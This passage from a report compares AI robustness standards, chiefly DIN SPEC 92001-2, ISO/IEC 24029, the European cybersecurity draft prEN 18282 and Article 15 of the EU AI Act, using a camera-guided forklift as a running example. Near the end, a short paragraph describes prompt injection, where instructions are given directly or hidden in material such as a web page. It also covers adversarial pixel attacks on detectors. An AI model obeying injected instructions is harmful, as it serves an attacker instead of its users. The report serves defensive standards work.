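A model can also decline to answer. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier with an extra "refusal" class for inputs too close to a boundary between two answers. On the forklift, a refusal could trigger slower driving, which is safer than a wrong "path clear", but frequent refusals would make the vehicle useless.

The forklift's manufacturer trains its network again with blurred and darkened images. It then retests the module on new images, because the ones that guided the changes would give too favourable a result:

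| Condition | Share of operating time | People found before | People found after | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99% |
| Blur | 8% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97% |
| Low light | 10% | 91.5% | 97.6% | 97% |
| Blur and low light | 2% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 97% |

The overall miss rate falls from about 2.0% to 1.1%, and false alarms stay within their limit. In normal conditions, however, the module now misses 0.8% of people, up from 0.6%. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that measures to improve robustness can reduce efficiency, explainability or fairness, so a retest should cover more than the weakness the company set out to fix.

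The module still fails when blur and low light occur together. More training might help, but the manufacturer chooses to limit the forklift's speed in dim aisles, which reduces motion blur. It retests the module at the lower speed and records the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

With 2,000 images, the measured low-light rate of 97.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 96.9% to 98.3%, which extends slightly below the 97% pass mark. If the manufacturer requires the whole interval to be above 97%, the module fails. The same rate on about 2,500 images would just pass. The manufacturer should therefore specify how much statistical certainty it requires when it sets a pass mark.

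Because attackers adapt, a tester who retests against attacks should design new ones with the defence in mind instead of only repeating the old ones. A new attack method is a reason to test again even if the forklift and its warehouse stay the same.

### Priority categories and risk classes

The consortium sorted the 53 requirements into priority categories, but DIN's summary does not name them. How far a company may deviate from a requirement should depend on the requirement's priority and the module's risk class.

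Safety engineers already use similar schemes. ISO 26262, a road vehicle standard whose vocabulary DIN lists among the references for Part 1, grades methods by how strongly it recommends them, and the grade can rise with the safety level a hazard requires. If Part 2's categories work similarly, a requirement that is practically binding for the forklift may be only advice for a program that sorts catalogue photographs.

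The risk class can also guide a company's choice of tests. A digital test may be enough for the photograph sorter, since a mistake only misplaces a picture. The forklift's manufacturer also needs evidence from the physical system and should document every unmet requirement.

### Life cycle phases and implementation

Although the requirements cover the whole life cycle, the headings in clause 5 follow the risk process, and DIN's summary does not assign individual requirements to phases. The nature of the work suggests this division:

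| Phase | Main robustness work |
|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Scope, pass marks, first threat model, estimates of likelihood and impact |
| Development | Robustness evaluation, mitigations, retests |
| Use and operation | Monitoring, updates to the threat model, retests after changes |
| Termination | Removing the module safely, keeping records, protecting copies of the model |

Attacks are still a concern at termination because a scrapped forklift may still contain the model. If other forklifts use the same model, anyone who extracts it gains white-box access to them all.

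During operation, a change in the warehouse can make both the risk estimate and the test results outdated. With dimmer lamps, low light might take up 30% of operating time instead of 10%. The runtime monitoring specification from DIN (2025) applies to this phase.

Part 2 ends with clause 6, about two pages of implementation guidelines. Judging by its title, the clause gives advice rather than further requirements, and it has little room for instructions on each of the 53 requirements. A company will have to settle many practical details itself, such as who approves a pass mark and how long to keep test data.

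Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a more recent checklist of 43 requirements for robustness audits, derived from 74 publications. They asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and about 81% of the ratings were positive. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. This would matter for the forklift if its module relied on another company's software, because an update could change the test results even if the manufacturer had not changed the model. The researchers have not yet tested the requirements in real audits.

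## Robustness in ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC standards

International and European standards on AI also cover attacks, noise and shifts in data. This overlap alone does not show that their writers used DIN SPEC 92001-2, since researchers had published on all these subjects before it appeared. Better evidence would be a citation of the German text, a definition with recognisably the same wording, or a committee record of a proposal based on it.

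The two most important committees are SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and its European counterpart JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. DIN represents Germany in ISO and CEN, so German experts could bring the specification into both committees. DIN and its electrotechnical partner DKE also published roadmaps for AI standardization in 2020 and 2022. These can show what German experts wanted, but whether the committees acted on it can only be established from their own texts and records.

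### One citation, of Part 1

The clearest reference to the DIN series is in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a technical report on testing AI systems. Its glossary has an entry for "AI quality metamodel" that cites DIN SPEC 92001 for the details. The entry draws on Part 1 of the series. The report came out in November 2020, a month before Part 2, and its glossary has no entry for robustness.

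The glossary defines "adversarial example", without citing a source, as a slightly altered input that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The DIN definition has a different central idea, which is that someone optimised the input.

The report came from SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, so the citation does not show that SC 42 worked with the German series. The citation may also disappear, because a periodic review of the report closed in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC catalogue data, and SC 42 is developing its own series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119.

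SC 42's main work on robustness is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. The first document, 24029-1, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview published only three months after the DIN specification. It gives no source for its definition of robustness. The second, 24029-2, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Where it cites a source for a definition, that source is always an ISO standard. The draft of the third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), has no DIN documents among the 18 entries in its bibliography.

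The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, also defines "adversarial example" without citing a source. When it does cite a source for a definition, it typically cites EU law or an ISO text.

For Part 2, the evidence shows only parallel development. JTC 21 has instead drawn on ISO/IEC. It adopted the text of 24029-1 as a European report, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and collaborated with SC 42 on 24029-2. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, also became a European standard, listed in DIN's *Software engineering* (2024).

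DIN has since published related documents. DIN/TS 92004, which DIN Media lists as a free pre-standard from July 2024, covers identifying and analysing AI risks over the whole life cycle. DIN SPEC 91527 (2025) covers monitoring AI systems in operation but not attacks. Both are national documents, so they do not show international uptake either.

### A broader definition of robustness

Under ISO/IEC 24029-1, an AI system is robust if it can keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, takes the same broad approach. In the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model, robustness is part of reliability, whereas in the DIN metamodel it is one of three pillars.

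"Any circumstances" includes more than disturbed inputs. A note to the definition mentions hardware failure, and the draft of 24029-3 adds changes made when a model is installed. For example, engineers often reduce the numerical precision of a neural network so that it runs on a small computer. The forklift's camera images would be the same, but rounding could change some of the labels the network gives them. ISO/IEC therefore recommends that developers assess the effect of such a change.

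If the definition is taken literally, no product could meet it. A forklift's camera, for example, cannot find people in complete darkness. ISO/IEC therefore asks for a more specific goal before testing. The overview gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague. A network might cope with unfamiliar inputs from its intended field of use but fail completely on inputs from another field.

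ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to the DIN pair of terms when it refers to conditions that can change "naturally or adversarially". Hendrycks and Dietterich had made a similar distinction in 2019, so the phrase is weak evidence that ISO/IEC borrowed from DIN. Unlike the DIN consortium, ISO/IEC does not base separate requirements on the distinction.

The draft of 24029-3 divides robustness in another way. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, and out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, ISO/IEC counts background noise as an in-domain problem and Austrian German as an out-of-distribution one. Adversarial examples are in-domain. Applied to the forklift, the two schemes give different groupings:

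| Disturbance | DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes optimised to hide a person | Adversarial | In-domain |
| Camera noise in a dim aisle | Corruption | In-domain |
| A rare posture, such as a worker lying behind a pallet | Corruption | In-domain |
| Use in an outdoor yard for which nobody designed it | Corruption | Out-of-distribution |

A manufacturer could use both the ISO/IEC and DIN divisions. A customer can use the ISO/IEC division to determine whether a failure lies within the use the manufacturer promised to support. The DIN division separates failures that an attacker seeks out from those that occur on their own, which matters more for estimating how often failures will happen.

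The draft is not entirely consistent about the boundary between in-domain and out-of-distribution data. It treats differently distributed data as out-of-distribution, for example when a system developed for equal numbers of male and female speakers is used by a group that is 80% male. But it also discusses robustness to distribution shift in the subclause on in-domain assessment. A developer could therefore find support for classifying a new warehouse with dimmer lamps as either in-domain or out-of-distribution.

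### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The overview in 24029-1 describes a common workflow for all robustness tests. A team states its goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the outcomes, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the team returns to the earlier step that was at fault. Compared with the five steps in the DIN specification, this workflow is mostly about testing. It has no separate step for estimating the likelihood and impact of a failure, although the later draft requires developers to identify and evaluate risks to robustness.

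**Statistical methods** measure performance on data. In the simplest version, the tester measures accuracy on a reference dataset and again on disturbed data, then compares the drop with a threshold t:

A(reference) − A(disturbed) < t

If the forklift's manufacturer allows a drop of two percentage points, the retrained module passes in low light but fails when blur is added. It found 99.2% of people in normal conditions, 97.6% in low light (a drop of 1.6 points) and 95.2% with blur and low light together (a drop of 4.0 points).

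This kind of test can be misleading on its own, because a poor module that found 90% of people in every condition would show no drop and count as robust. The manufacturer therefore also needs a minimum accuracy, like the pass marks it set in its scope step.

Another statistical test checks whether an output stays the same after a change to the input that should not affect it. For text, a tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and count how often the answer changes. Testers don't have to label the data, so large tests are easier to run, but a module that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass.

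For rare failures, the draft refers to techniques from reliability engineering. Ordinary random testing becomes expensive here. If a module makes no errors in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a single failure. Some methods split the problem into stages that come progressively closer to failure:

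P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate events that happen in a tenth of cases. The result still depends on how well the simulated disturbances match real ones.

**Formal methods** replace sampling with proof. As 24029-2 explains, an engineer first describes the network as a mathematical function, then states the required property and finally applies a verification technique. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A typical property is stability:

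f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D

Here x is an image, f(x) is the network's label for it, and D is the set of permitted variations. One of ISO/IEC's examples is an image of a car that should keep its label when rotated by any angle up to five degrees. A proof covers every angle in that range, while a statistical test could try only some of them.

The proof applies only to that image, however. ISO/IEC calls this local robustness. Global properties hold for all possible inputs, but they are hard to state for images because a single pixel has no meaning. They are more practical for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, whose inputs have a physical meaning and known limits.

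Besides stability, 24029-2 covers sensitivity (how much an output varies) and relevance (which inputs influence the output most). A relevance check could show whether a network recognises vehicles by their wheels or by something in the background. The standard also covers reachability, which concerns a sequence of actions. For the forklift, this would mean checking whether it could ever come too close to a person to stop in time. The check requires a model of the forklift and its surroundings, and an error in that model would undermine the proof.

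**Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example in field trials. They can reveal problems that nobody included in a dataset. Because they involve subjective assessments, another team may not be able to reproduce the results. ISO/IEC therefore considers it usually necessary to combine empirical methods with statistical ones.

The third document will deal only with statistical methods. The vote on its draft closed in April 2026, but ISO/IEC still lists the project as under development, so the text could change before publication. The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It proposes counting misclassifications under attacks that change the input by no more than a fixed amount, and it names a few attack methods. The DIN specification has about twelve pages on adversarial robustness, including a threat model. A developer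 who followed only the ISO/IEC clause would get an error rate but little help in deciding what an attacker could realistically do.

### Article 15 and the European drafts

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses, including with adversarial examples.

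These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

JTC 21 has a detailed draft, prEN 18282, for the fifth paragraph of Article 15. It covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data, tampered models, attacks on confidential information and flaws in the model itself. Its summary of these threats repeats Article 15 almost word for word. Such close overlap is a sign of borrowing, and it is missing in the case of the DIN specification.

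Under the European draft, a company determines the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, selects measures and tests them. The clause on adversarial testing has headings for the choice of attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The draft is close to the adversarial half of the DIN specification, but both documents resemble ordinary risk management, and the draft cites ISO 31000 for its definition of likelihood.

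The draft also covers hostile text written by hand, which fits the DIN definition poorly because it does not require a small change to a normal input. It defines prompt injection as a separate attack. In the direct form, the attacker gives the AI system instructions as input. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in material that the system will later process, such as a web page.

According to DIN, the project began in November 2024. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months later than scheduled, and publication is planned for January 2027. The standard will give companies a presumption of conformity only if the EU cites it in its Official Journal after publication.

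Work on the fourth paragraph is much less advanced. JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of a series on trustworthiness. The project entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives May 2025 as the start and describes general requirements for AI systems in all sectors. A later entry for the same work item, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, probably left over from the earlier plan, but its abstract describes a document on transparency. In Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg overview from July, the first part covers logging, the second is called "Transparency" and the third covers human oversight, so none of them covers robustness.

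The subject returned on 4 August 2026, two days after the original application date of Article 15, when a separate project began for a fifth part titled "Robustness". DIN gives the part's planned number as DIN EN 18229-5.

European work therefore seems to be dividing roughly into adversarial and corruption robustness. The cybersecurity draft, under Working Group 5, covers adversarial inputs, while Working Group 4 is responsible for the robustness project. The AI Act is enough to explain this division without any influence from DIN, because the two projects correspond to two paragraphs of Article 15. How closely the division will match the DIN pair depends on the scope of EN 18229-5, which so far has little more than a title. The fourth paragraph of Article 15 also covers faults inside a system, as well as disturbed data.

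Dividing the work this way allows security specialists to write the rules on attacks, but it could leave a gap when both kinds of disturbance occur together. If wear on the forklift's camera makes an attack easier, for example, the module could pass each team's tests and still fail under the combination. A careful company could include wear under the cybersecurity draft's heading for operating and deployment circumstances, but the division of work doesn't ensure that it will.

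### Who should set the thresholds

None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy that every AI system must keep under disturbance. The draft of 24029-3 requires developers to set a threshold before testing, based on the task and context, and to justify it. DIN SPEC 92001-2 likewise leaves the figures to the organisation.

The objection to this approach is that such standards are too vague to protect anyone. Two forklift manufacturers could set very different pass thresholds and both claim to have followed the standard. The problem is worse if a standard gives a presumption of conformity, because a market authority would then have to show that a company's threshold was inadequate even though the company had followed the prescribed procedure.

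A single figure for all products would hardly be better. A rate of 90% may be acceptable for sorting catalogue photographs and far too low for detecting people. Even for one type of product, the test conditions must also be fixed for the figure to mean much, since a company could reach it by using milder blur. In its draft, ISO/IEC recommends using scores based on the separation of data or the curvature of a network's output only to compare models, not to judge a system by its score.

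The stronger case is for dividing the task between general and product-specific standards. A general standard can require companies to fix their thresholds in advance, test relevant combinations of disturbances and disclose the test conditions. Product standards can then set the numbers. A standard for driverless forklifts, for example, could specify the light level, test dummies, distance and minimum detection rate, so that customers could compare vehicles directly. Writing it would require accident data and agreement among manufacturers, users and safety authorities, which a general AI committee is not well placed to obtain.
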